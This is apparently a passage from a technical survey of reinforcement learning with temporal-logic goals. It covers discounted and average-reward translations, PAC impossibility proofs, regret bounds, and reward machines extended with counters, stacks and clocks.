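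A reward of 1 on arrival is only one candidate. Theorem 1 of Alur and colleagues covers every discounted reward with values between 0 and 1, including rewards that depend on the whole history. The proof uses the same two actions and adjusts their probabilities after the designer has fixed the reward and γ:

1. Let action 1 always reach the goal, and let the robot never leave the waiting state. Action 1 now succeeds and action 2 fails, so action 1 must have the higher return, say by ε.
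2. Choose a time t so late that all rewards after t add up to at most ε/2.
3. Let the robot leave the waiting state with a probability so small that it is almost certainly still there at time t. The return of action 2 rises by little more than ε/2, so it is still lower than that of action 1.
4. Lower the success probability of action 1 to just below 1, so that its return is still the higher one.

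Action 2 now succeeds with certainty and action 1 does not, but the reward favours action 1.

The bound on the rewards is essential. Without it, a designer could give a reward of γ^(−t) for first reaching the goal at step t, which would cancel the discount and make the expected return equal the probability of success. At γ = 0.95, this reward is about 169 at step 100 and about 2 × 10²² at step 1,000. No finite reward machine can output rewards that grow without limit.

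Safety formulas have the opposite problem, since discounting gives late failures little weight. Suppose action 1 leads a robot into danger at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps it safe forever, while action 2 leads to a state where it meets danger with probability 0.001 per step. With a penalty of 1 for danger and γ = 0.95, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1 for action 1 and about 0.019 for action 2. The robot therefore chooses action 2, even though it will then eventually meet danger with probability 1.

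Discounted reward is difficult to use in place of a temporal-logic goal because a small change in the transition probabilities can make a policy's satisfaction probability jump, while its discounted return changes only slightly for a fixed γ and a bounded reward. For example, a robot that has zero probability of leaving its waiting state never reaches the goal, but raising that probability to one in a billion at each step makes the robot eventually reach the goal with certainty.

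Alur and colleagues use a jump of this kind to prove a second limit on discounting. They let the translation change the environment as well as the reward, as the sink does, provided a simulator can make the change without knowing P and uses at most one step of the original environment for each step of the changed one. Even with this freedom, no translation from safety formulas to discounted reward can guarantee that near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the formula.

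### Average reward from labels alone

Limit-average reward can jump in the same way, because a finite wait does not affect a long-run mean. For "eventually goal", a two-state machine is enough. It gives 0 until the goal appears in a label and 1 at every step afterwards. A trace that reaches the goal, however late, averages 1 and any other trace averages 0, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. In the two-action example, it is 0.9 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, for every positive p. Swapping the two rewards gives a machine for "never danger". This is Theorem 2 of Alur and colleagues. The machine reads only labels, so the designer can use it unchanged in any environment.

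By Theorem 3, no machine of this kind works for "always eventually b". A reward of 1 for each b fails because, like a reward of 1 at each accepting state, it depends on how often b occurs. A timer helps somewhat. If the machine gives 1 at every step where b has occurred in the last 100 steps, any trace with b at least once every 100 steps has an average reward of 1. But a trace with b once every 10,000 steps has an average of 0.01, so the agent would prefer a 2% chance of reaching a place where b is always true to this trace.

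A longer timer fails in the same way when the gaps are longer, and the proof extends this to every finite machine. A machine that reads only empty labels eventually repeats a loop of states, and so does one that reads only b. Every b-loop must have a higher average reward than every empty loop, because an environment could let the agent choose between them, and only the b-loop satisfies the formula. The machine has finitely many loops, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0.

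A trace can take the machine around an empty loop many times, then contain a b, then lead the machine back to the same loop, and repeat this forever. There is always a way back because Alur and colleagues choose the loop in a part of the machine that it cannot leave. The trace contains b infinitely often, but with enough rounds of the empty loop, its average is within ε/2 of that loop's average, and so at least ε/2 below that of any b-loop.

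An environment can have two actions, one that produces this trace with certainty and another that leads to a future of only b with probability slightly below 1 and to a dead end otherwise. If that probability is close enough to 1, the second action has the higher average reward, even though the first is more likely to satisfy the formula.

The proof assumes that the designer uses the same machine for all environments. Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows S, A and L could build a suitable machine for each environment. This knowledge helps, for example, in a deterministic environment with 50 states, where a timer of 50 steps works because a robot that can keep returning to b can do so at least once every 50 steps. But if even one transition has an unknown probability, the gaps between visits to b can be of any length.

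### A machine that records transitions

In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answered the open question by constructing a limit-average reward machine for every ω-regular objective. These machines read states and actions as well as labels.

Suppose a robot at a dock must satisfy "always eventually charger". At each step it can idle or call a shuttle, which comes with a small unknown probability and takes it to a charger. From the charger, it can only return to the dock. If the shuttle comes about once in 1,000 steps, a reward of 1 for each visit to the charger averages about 0.001 per step. The solution is to reward every step the robot spends in the loop between dock and charger, including the steps spent waiting for the shuttle.

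The dock and the charger form an accepting end component. The machine should not reward every step inside it, because a robot that idles at the dock forever also stays inside. The machine therefore selects one action for each state, here "call" at the dock and "return" at the charger. A robot that follows these actions forever visits both states infinitely often with probability one. If it takes any other action in the component, the machine stops giving reward.

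Le and colleagues prove that every accepting end component contains a smaller one with a single action per state. These smaller components can overlap, so the machine ranks them in a fixed order and takes each state's action from the highest-ranked component that contains that state.

To build the machine, the designer needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. The machine consists of the Rabin automaton and one extra state indicating that rewards have stopped. An algorithm can construct it in polynomial time by finding the largest accepting end components and removing surplus actions from each.

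Without this knowledge, the designer cannot tell whether the component exists, because the shuttle may have been withdrawn from service. A machine built on the assumption that the shuttle still runs would then reward the robot for calling forever, although it never charges. The general machine therefore records every transition of the product seen so far and finds end components in this record. A robot that keeps calling receives 0 per step until the shuttle has taken it to the charger and it has returned once, and 1 per step from then on. Its average reward tends to 1 however rarely the shuttle comes, and is 0 if the shuttle never comes.

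The record can be misleading at first. In the earlier example, the robot may fall down the stairs between the ward and the charger. Until the first fall, the record contains no transition out of the loop, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. After the fall, the reward is 0 because the basement has no charger. The long-run average is 0 for every positive probability of falling, so this method has no threshold like the one for λ.

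A new transition can also change which actions the machine should select. If the machine has stopped giving rewards, it therefore allows them again whenever the robot makes a transition that is not yet in the record. The product has finitely many transitions, so the robot can exploit this only finitely many times.

Two inequalities show that the translation preserves optimality. Write A(π) for the average reward of a policy π, and Sat(π) for its satisfaction probability.

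- *For every policy π, A(π) ≤ Sat(π).* A trace with an average of 1 eventually stays in a component and follows the selected actions. With probability one, every possible outcome of these actions has then occurred, so the component exists in the real environment and the trace satisfies the formula.
- *For every policy π, some policy π′ has A(π′) ≥ Sat(π).* The policy π′ copies π until it reaches a suitable component and then follows the selected actions.

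By the second inequality, the highest average reward is at least the highest satisfaction probability. By the first, a policy that achieves this average satisfies the formula with at least that probability, so it is optimal for the formula. Similarly, a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. Limit-average reward can give this guarantee, unlike discounted reward, because it can jump when the satisfaction probability does.

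The average reward is a poor measure of other policies. A robot that idles once between any two shuttle rides satisfies the formula with certainty, but its average reward is 0.

Theorem 3 covers only machines that read nothing but labels, so it does not apply to this one. A label-only machine cannot distinguish a long wait for the shuttle from a long stay in a place with no charger. The new machine can, because it reads that the robot is at the dock and has recorded the transition from there to the charger. It also differs for each environment, since its memory is a set of that environment's transitions.

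Memory is still necessary. The petrol-station example showed that a single-step average reward can fail in a fully known environment. Le and colleagues give a second example with an objective like the charger formula, whose truth does not depend on any finite beginning. To handle the case where the shuttle never comes, the fixed reward for waiting has to be lower than the reward for staying at a permanent charger. But if the shuttle comes very rarely, the average reward for waiting is still close to that lower reward, so the robot prefers a slightly risky route to the permanent charger.

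### The size of the machine and later work

Each state of the general machine combines a state of the Rabin automaton, a flag for whether rewards have stopped, and a set of recorded transitions. The product has up to |S|² · |A| · |Q| transitions, where Q is the set of automaton states. With ten environment states, four actions and three automaton states, there are up to 1,200 transitions and so up to 2¹²⁰⁰ possible sets. A designer who knows which transitions are possible needs a machine with only four states.

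In a single run the record only grows, so the machine goes through at most 1,201 records. But each episode starts with an empty record, and the transitions may come in a different order. A learner that stores a value for every state of the product would need separate entries for each record it encounters.

Later algorithms avoid the problem by storing what they know about the transitions once, in the learner, instead of in the reward machine's state. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the set of states from which an agent can satisfy an ω-regular objective with certainty depends only on which transitions are possible. The agent then has to reach this set with the highest probability, which their algorithm learns to do directly, without a reward. They object that Le and colleagues' paper includes no implementation and that its learning method relies on discount factors unconnected to the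 environment.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) extends the problem to two sets of states. The agent maximises the probability of visiting the first set infinitely often, subject to visiting the second infinitely often with probability at least q. In one example, the agent can go from a central state to either of two targets and then has to return. By alternating between the targets, it visits both infinitely often with certainty.

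Building one of Le and colleagues' machines for each target does not work here. Each machine stops giving reward when the agent goes to the other target, so an agent that alternates earns an average of 0 from both. With q = ½, the agent does best under these rewards by picking one target at random and always going there. This gives an average of ½ for the first target, although alternating achieves a probability of 1.

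Wagner and colleagues collapse each maximal end component into a single state. This reduces the problem to reaching the right components, which they then convert into an average-reward problem with a constraint. The conversion requires knowing the end components but not the exact probabilities. They prove that if any policy meets the constraint, an optimal one needs only one bit of memory and a random choice between two policies at the start.

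Kazemi and colleagues have also extended their average-reward method to "weakly communicating" environments, in which some states need not be reachable from the rest.

### Training with a fixed discount factor

Theorem 1 implies that to choose γ, a designer needs some information about the time to success as well as the formula and the list of states. Discounting can still be useful in a particular environment.

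A simple bound shows how much. Suppose the agent receives 1 on reaching the goal. Let the best policy succeed with probability q, and let its successful runs take T steps on average. Because γᵏ ≥ 1 − k(1 − γ), this policy is worth at least q(1 − T(1 − γ)). A policy that succeeds with probability q′ is worth at most q′. So the best policy has the higher value whenever

1 − γ < (q − q′)/(qT)

In the two-action example, T is 101 and the bound requires γ to be above about 0.9990, slightly higher than the exact threshold of 0.9989. If the best policy takes 500 steps on average and the designer wants to rule out policies that are at least five percentage points worse, any γ above 0.9999 is enough.

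*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same effect in tasks where a checker gives a final reward of 1 or 0. When γ is close enough to 1, policies are ranked by their probability of success, and the length of successful runs only breaks ties. Designers often want this ordering, but the discount factor above which it holds, called the Blackwell discount factor, depends on the environment and on the policies allowed. Kazemi and colleagues add that this factor is hard to estimate, and that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

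One response is to raise γ during training. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. In the two-action example, γ passes the threshold in round 902. The designer does not need to know the threshold, but also cannot tell when γ has passed it.

Another option is to set the discount factor γ to 1, which works if every run ends. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, fix the value at 1 in goal states and 0 in other terminal states, and run Q-learning without discounting. They prove that it finds the correct values if the environment has no end components outside the terminal states, so that every policy eventually ends the run with probability one. The proof uses the expected time until the run ends in place of γ.

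The two-action example meets this condition for every positive p, so the robot learns the values 0.9 and 1. If the robot could also idle in the waiting state, the condition would fail. Collapsing the end components restores it, but the designer or the learner has to find them first.

If all episodes have the same length, the designer can also wait until the last step to reward success. Discounting then reduces every success by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is correct for any γ. The discounted reward can become very small, though. With γ = 0.95 and 200 steps, for example, a reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.00004.

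In all other cases, a designer who trains with a γ below 1 should not read the return as a probability of success. The fraction of test runs that reach the goal gives a direct estimate of that probability, provided the runs are long enough for slow policies to finish.

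## What can be learned from finitely many samples

How long a test run needs to be depends on transition probabilities that the designer does not know, and so does the number of samples needed to learn a good policy. For most LTL formulas, no fixed number of samples is enough to find such a policy in every environment, whichever reward or algorithm the designer uses.

### The PAC guarantee

An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, for any error ε and failure probability δ, it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. It may use N samples (observed transitions), where N grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The same N must work for all transition probabilities, since the learner does not know them.

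PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward. With γ = 0.95, rewards after step 100 carry only 0.6% of the total weight, so a transition too rare to appear in a large sample is also too rare to change the return much.

Satisfaction probability gives no such guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm for all environments if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed horizon H, the first H labels always determine whether a trace satisfies it. "Coffee within ten steps" is finitary, but "eventually coffee", "never danger" and "always eventually charger" are not.

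### Two environments that look alike

The proof for "eventually goal" uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions, and each action has probability p of moving it out of that state. In environment 1, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to a dead end. In environment 2, the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the correct action reaches the goal with probability one, however small p is.

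1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the action that moves the agent out leads to the goal in exactly one of them. If ε is below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
2. Until the learner sees an exit from the waiting state, its samples carry no information about which environment it is in. So in at least one of the two, its chance of returning a good policy is at most ½.
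3. The probability that N samples contain no exit is at least (1 − p)^N.

In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. For this to be at most δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

At δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,609 samples for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, even though the environments still have only three states and two actions. The bound is the same for every ε below ½, so accepting a larger error within that range does not help. Letting the learner sample any state and action directly, instead of moving through the environment, does not help either.

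Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other non-finitary formula by changing the labels. If no finite horizon settles a formula, some repeating pattern of labels satisfies or violates it when continued forever, but after any number of repetitions a different continuation can still reverse the result. For "always eventually charger", the pattern can be "charger" at every step, and an endless stretch without a charger reverses the result. The waiting state produces the pattern, one exit continues it forever, and the other exit reverses the result, so the agent faces the same choice as before.

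### Testing published algorithms

Yang and colleagues also measured how quickly published algorithms learn. They combined five reward schemes, including Hahn and colleagues' sink and Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors, with three learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA(λ)). Each of the 15 combinations learned "eventually goal" in an environment like the two above and on a grid with traps.

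For the small environment, the experiments used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, giving 105 settings for each algorithm. A run counted as successful if its policy was within ε = 0.1 of the best. Each setting was repeated until the estimated success rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.01, which takes about 2,500 runs when the true rate is ½.

For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the sample size increased, and smaller values of p required more samples. The other algorithms and the grid gave similar results. The experiment shows that these algorithms have the predicted weakness, but only the proof rules out a better algorithm.

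The paper says that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate "grows exponentially" as p decreases, which is easy to misread. The values of p are spaced geometrically, each about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, and the lower bound rises by about the same factor each time:

| p | Lower bound on N at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.032 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.0032 | 509 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |

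The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of steps down the table, but only roughly in proportion to 1/p. Faster growth is not necessary, because a learner that keeps sampling from the waiting state, and guesses if it never sees an exit, needs exactly the number of samples in the table.

### Why a nearly correct model is not enough

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. Suppose a robot starts in room 1 and can either stay there or move permanently to room 2. One room is always safe, and in the other the robot meets danger with a small probability η at each step. A policy that is nearly optimal when room 1 is safe almost always keeps the robot there, so it almost certainly fails when room 2 is the safe one.

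In this version of the guarantee, the learner outputs a policy after every step and, with probability at least 0.9, at most N of these policies are bad. If η is small enough, the robot probably meets no danger in the first 2N + 1 steps. For N = 1,000,000, η = 1/19,000,000 makes this at least 90% likely. The learner then sees the same thing whichever room is safe. The guarantee would require most of its policies to be good if room 1 is safe and most to be good if room 2 is safe, which is impossible because no policy is good in both cases.

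This result covers safety formulas as a class, while Yang and colleagues' result applies to each non-finitary formula separately. Limit-average reward can express safety, so it has no PAC algorithm either.

A tiny change in a transition probability can move the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. Both proofs rely on this jump, which also rules out discounted translations. A learner that estimates transition probabilities from samples always has a slightly wrong model. With discounted reward, the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment. Alur and colleagues adapt an example by Littman and colleagues to show that safety formulas lack this property. However small the allowed error, the best policy for a slightly wrong model can have a satisfaction probability of 0 in an environment where 1 is possible.

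### Deadlines and operators that expire

A designer can make a formula finitary by adding a deadline. The learner then works on the product of the environment and a DFA and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. The task ends after H steps. Yang and colleagues use an existing algorithm for such tasks to derive a sample bound with terms proportional to H³/ε² and H⁴/ε. The bound does not depend on the transition probabilities, but doubling the deadline can multiply it by up to 16, and the DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

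The deadline can also change which policy is best. In the previous section's example, action 1 reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9, while action 2 leads to a waiting state from which the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.01 per step. Action 2 is better only if the deadline allows at least 230 steps of waiting.

In 2017, Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed *geometric LTL* (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. For a single "eventually goal", an expiry probability of 0.1 is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9 on the reward for reaching the goal, so PAC algorithms exist. But GLTL shares the drawback of discounting. Action 2 reaches the goal before expiry with probability of only about 0.08, compared with 0.9 for action 1.

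Yang and colleagues left the learnability of GLTL in general to later research, but conjectured that reward schemes such as the sink are PAC-learnable when their parameters are fixed. That guarantee would apply to the modified objective, not the original formula.

### Knowing something about the environment

A little knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee for the original formula. In the two-environment example, a learner that knows p is at least 0.001 can stop after 1,609 samples. A learner that knows which transitions are possible needs no samples, because it can already tell which action leads to the goal. Published PAC algorithms for LTL rely on such knowledge. One by Brázdil and colleagues needs the smallest positive transition probability, and one by Fu and Topcu needs the set of possible transitions.

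PAC algorithms for average reward use the *mixing time*, which measures how long a policy takes to come close to its long-run average. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, define a counterpart that needs no reward function. Under a fixed memoryless policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The policy's *ε-recurrence time* is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of such a set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an environment is the largest such T over all memoryless policies.

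The ω-PAC algorithm takes T as input and works on the product MDP. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled it k times, where k is large enough to estimate the transition probabilities to within ε/(|S|T). For all other pairs, it assumes that the action leads straight to success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the model and repeats. The optimistic assumption encourages exploration because an action looks certain to succeed until it has been sampled enough. The algorithm stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs within T steps. With high probability, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and automaton, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

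The difficulty is finding T. If the designer knows only the smallest positive transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues give the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

The formula's bound on the recurrence time T can be extremely loose. In the two-environment example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the recurrence time is about 2,300 steps, but the formula gives about 18 billion. For ten states and p_min = 0.1, the formula gives about 600 billion. A designer who guesses a smaller T may lose the guarantee without any sign of this in the samples.

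A designer can also use the recurrence time to test a learned policy. The designer runs the policy repeatedly for T steps and counts a run as successful if the states the policy keeps revisiting meet the acceptance condition. With 600 runs and T chosen for ε = 0.05, there is at least a 90% probability that the fraction of successful runs is within 0.1 of the satisfaction probability.

A designer who knows p_min but has limited time can settle for a best-effort answer. For formulas such as "eventually goal", Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs within a time budget and returns a policy with a guaranteed bound on its error. The bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy. Perez and colleagues note that this algorithm also relies on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability.

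### Learning in the limit

Alur and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee, *convergence in the limit*. It requires the values of the learner's successive policies to approach the best possible value with probability one, but doesn't bound how long this takes. They asked whether any algorithm achieves it for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives such an algorithm, based on its translation to average reward.

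In round k, the algorithm calls a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

so with probability one, only finitely many rounds fail. In the successful rounds, policies with too low an average reward eventually drop out. As the discount factor approaches 1, such a policy falls further and further behind in discounted reward, while the allowed error shrinks. From some round on, every policy the algorithm returns has the best average reward and is therefore optimal for the formula.

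This does not contradict the impossibility of PAC learning, because convergence in the limit allows N to depend on the environment, while PAC learning requires one N that works for every environment.

In the two-environment example, a simple learner can keep trying actions until it sees an exit and then always choose the action that leads to the goal. For every positive p, it succeeds with probability one, after 1/p samples on average. But for any N fixed in advance, the environment could have p = 1/(100N), and the learner would then have a 99% chance of seeing no exit in N samples. So although the learner eventually succeeds, no one can say beforehand how many samples it will need. The algorithm in the paper has the further drawback that its output doesn't show whether it has reached the round after which all its policies are optimal.

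### Regret bounds for a known reward machine

More can be learned from finitely many samples when the goal is to maximize the reward itself and a known finite-state machine generates that reward. With discounting, the standard PAC algorithms apply to the product MDP.

For average reward, researchers often bound the *regret*. If g* is the best long-run average reward, the regret after T steps is Tg* minus the total reward the agent has received. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, study an agent that observes the machine's state but does not know the environment's transition probabilities. For a deterministic machine, their algorithm has a regret of at most

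D · √(O·A·T·(O + log(T/δ)))

up to a constant factor, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Here O is the number of environment states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter of the product: the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy.

UCRL2, a standard algorithm for average reward, can also learn on the product, but it treats the product as an arbitrary MDP with QO states, where Q is the number of machine states. Even with the same improved statistical estimates, its bound is

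D · √(Q·O·A·T·(Q·O + log T)).

This is larger by a factor of between √Q and Q, depending on the length of the run. For a machine with nine states, the factor is between 3 and 9. Since the average loss per step falls as 1/√T, the bounds suggest that UCRL2 needs between 9 and 81 times as many steps to reach the same average loss. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller or larger.

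The learner needs fewer samples because it can pool data across machine states. A robot's chance of slipping on a given square does not depend on whether it is carrying coffee, so one estimate works for every machine state. With 100 squares, four actions and nine machine states, the learner estimates 400 distributions instead of 3,600.

Bourel and colleagues' regret bound improves further when each label moves the machine only to nearby states. Their full bound replaces D in the main term with distances between machine states that are reachable in one step. In an example where the machine's states form a ring, this reduces the main term by a further factor of about Q. They also prove that for some environments and machines, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times √(D·O·A·T), even if it knows the machine and its rewards.

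The upper bound is compatible with the result that average reward has no PAC algorithm, because D depends on the transition probabilities. The agent can run the algorithm without knowing D, but the designer needs D to calculate how many steps are enough.

The bound also assumes that the agent can reach every product state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The four-state coffee automaton violates this assumption because it never leaves *finished*. The general machine that translates LTL into average reward also violates it, because its record of transitions only grows. The two-state coffee machine, which returns to *clear* after each delivery, can satisfy the assumption if new requests keep arriving.

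## Rewards that need counters, clocks or measured quantities

The learning results so far assume a machine with finitely many states. Such a machine cannot compute the parcel reward, which a robot receives whenever it has delivered as many parcels as it has picked up. To handle rewards like this, researchers have extended reward machines with counters, stacks, clocks and registers for real numbers.

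The product MDP still works with these additions, provided the machine is deterministic and the product includes its full memory. However, the memory can have infinitely many contents, and a learner cannot store a separate value for each. Researchers therefore limit the length of episodes, group similar contents, or let the agent observe only part of the memory. Grouping and partial observation can change which policy is best, and so can the extra rewards that several of these papers add to speed up learning.

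### Counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that hold whole numbers and never go below zero. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the label and which counters are zero, and it can add a constant to each counter or subtract one. In the paper's running example, a cell on a grid shows the letter A for the first N visits and B afterwards, where N varies between episodes. The agent must visit the cell until B appears and then visit another cell, marked C, exactly N times.

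An automaton with one counter and two states, plus a final state, can reward the agent for N As followed by a B and then N Cs. In the first state, each A adds 1 to the counter. B moves the automaton to the second state, where each C subtracts 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the counter reaches zero. No finite-state machine can do this for every N. With two counters, these automata can compute anything that a computer program can.

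Each product state includes the counter values. If episodes last at most 100 steps and a counter rises by at most 1 per step, one counter has 101 possible values and two have 10,201 combinations. With such a limit, a finite machine could also compute the reward by using a separate state for each count, and its product would be about as large. In practice, counters therefore mainly make the machine easier to write. For an office task with a random amount of mail and one coffee per recipient, Bester and colleagues use a machine with three states and two counters, while the equivalent reward machine grows with the maximum amount of mail.

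Their main experiment used a similar letter task with 40 trials per method. The counting automaton needed fewer samples than ordinary reward machines, but the researchers trained a separate reward machine and policy for each value of N. Part of the reduction therefore comes from learning all the values together, which a single larger reward machine would also allow. On a task without counting, delivering exactly one item of mail, the two approaches performed similarly over 10 trials.

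### Numbers in events

A counting automaton reads only true-or-false propositions. If the agent sees the number 7 on a sign, the designer needs a separate label for "the sign shows 7". *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by using a language with variables, originally designed for checking software while it runs. A specification can bind n to the number on the sign and then require n visits to D.

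The machine's state is the part of the specification still to be satisfied, much as in progression. After a sign showing 4, the remainder includes "D four times", and after one visit to D it includes "D three times". The product pairs the environment's state with this remainder, so it has infinitely many states if the numbers have no limit.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the language on a grid where the agent reads N from a sign, visits B and C, and then visits D N times, with N from 1 to 10. Their machine learned the task for every value. The counting automata failed for N above 3, but only because the researchers had defined the automata's inputs only up to 3. For smaller N, their machine learned faster than a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning. It learned more slowly than one with *counterfactual updates*, which use each real step to update the values for every possible machine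 state and count.

A second experiment fixed N at 1, so a finite machine would have been enough. It compared the new method with RMLGym, an earlier system that computes rewards from the same language but does not include the monitor's state in the agent's observations. Over 1,000 episodes, the new method learned the task reliably and RMLGym did not. The new method succeeded with or without intermediate rewards for progress through the specification, and reached consistent success slightly earlier without them. The gain came from letting the agent observe the monitor's state and did not require greater expressive power or intermediate rewards.

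The paper also claims that counting automata need more and more states or counters for a task such as "after N visits to A, go to C if N is below M, and otherwise to D", but one counter is enough. The first visit to A sets the counter to M − 1, and each later visit subtracts 1 unless the counter is already zero. When B ends the counting phase, the counter is zero if and only if N is at least M.

### Stacks

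Suppose a robot has to find treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the same route. A counter can record the length of the route but can't easily record its turns. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack, a list in which the machine can read and change only the top item. On the way out, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way back, each move has to be the opposite of the top item, which the machine then removes.

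The full product contains every possible stack, and the number of stacks grows exponentially with the length of the route. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that observe only the top k items on the stack. In the maze, k = 1 is enough because the next move back depends only on the top item. For a 20 × 20 maze and a machine with four states, such a policy must distinguish at most 8,000 cases, however long the route is.

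In other tasks, an agent that sees only the top of the stack cannot do as well as one that sees all of it. In one test, the stack holds one to five paint stains and the agent should request one unit of soap per stain. An agent that observes only the top item cannot tell one stain from five. Of the five agents trained, only the one that observed the whole stack learned the best policy.

According to the paper, top-k policies are optimal if any two product states that differ only below the top k items have the same value and the same optimal actions. Requiring equal values is stricter than necessary because, with discounting, a robot with a longer way back has a lower value even if its next move is the same.

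Counting automata can also store the route, as a number in base 4. But Varricchione and colleagues prove that for a similar task, the number of counter combinations any counting automaton needs grows exponentially with episode length. A policy that observes the full stack can have the same problem, so the saving comes from observing only the top of the stack.

The maze experiments are consistent with this. The agent that observed only the top item learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent that observed the full stack and the agent that used a counting automaton with Q-learning both succeeded only in the smallest maze. A counting automaton with counterfactual updates failed in all three. The counting automata had a further disadvantage because episodes also ended after a fixed amount of computing time, and storing the route as a number takes many operations.

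Unbounded memory was more clearly useful in a delivery task. Agents trained with four deliveries per episode later completed eight, whereas a finite machine built for four deliveries would have had no states for the other four. The agents used a hierarchical method in which the policies for individual deliveries observed only the top item in memory.

### Clocks

A *timed reward machine* has clocks that measure elapsed time. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines machines whose transitions can depend on conditions such as "clock x is at most 14" and can reset clocks to zero. At each step the agent chooses a delay and an action, and the action takes one unit of time. The designer can attach rewards or penalties to transitions and to time spent waiting. In a taxi task, for example, the machine can reward slow driving but require the taxi to pick up its passenger by time 14.

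With *digital clocks*, all times are whole numbers. If M is the largest number in the machine's conditions, all clock values above M have the same effect, so each clock needs only M + 2 values and the product is finite. A finite reward machine that reads the delays could compute the same reward, so digital clocks shorten the description without adding expressive power.

With *real-time clocks*, delays can be any real numbers, the product is infinite, and there may be no optimal policy. Roy and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes two moves and must wait more than 0 but less than 1 unit of time before the first. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 0.1 gives a return of about 11.13. Shorter delays bring the return closer to 11.3, but a delay of 0 breaks the rule and gives −3.7. With digital clocks the agent has to choose 0 or 1, and neither gives a positive return.

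Grouping clock values that satisfy the same conditions now and as time passes makes the real-time product finite. The agent can then choose times just before or just after whole numbers. Q-learning on this product finds a policy within any chosen ε of the best possible return, but the proof covers only discount factors close enough to 1.

The products are large, but the agents visited only a small part of them:

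| Task | Product with digital clocks | States visited | Product with real-time clocks | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second machine | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, first machine | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

One experiment tested the effect of denser feedback by comparing two machines with the same states and clocks. A taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach a green zone within the next 15 and drop the passenger off within another 15. The first machine gave a reward only for completing the whole task, while the second also rewarded each condition met along the way. The agent learned the task reliably only with the second machine.

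However, intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose meeting each of the three conditions earns a reward of 1, without discounting. A policy that always meets the first two and meets the third half the time earns 2.5 on average. A policy that meets all three with probability 0.7 and otherwise meets none earns 2.1 on average, although it completes the task more often.

### Degrees of satisfaction

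*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. A proposition such as "balanced" might be 1 when a pole is upright and fall to 0 as it tilts. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually φ" takes the highest value of φ on the trace, and "always φ" takes the lowest. A monitor stores these running maxima and minima in registers and, at every step, gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight.

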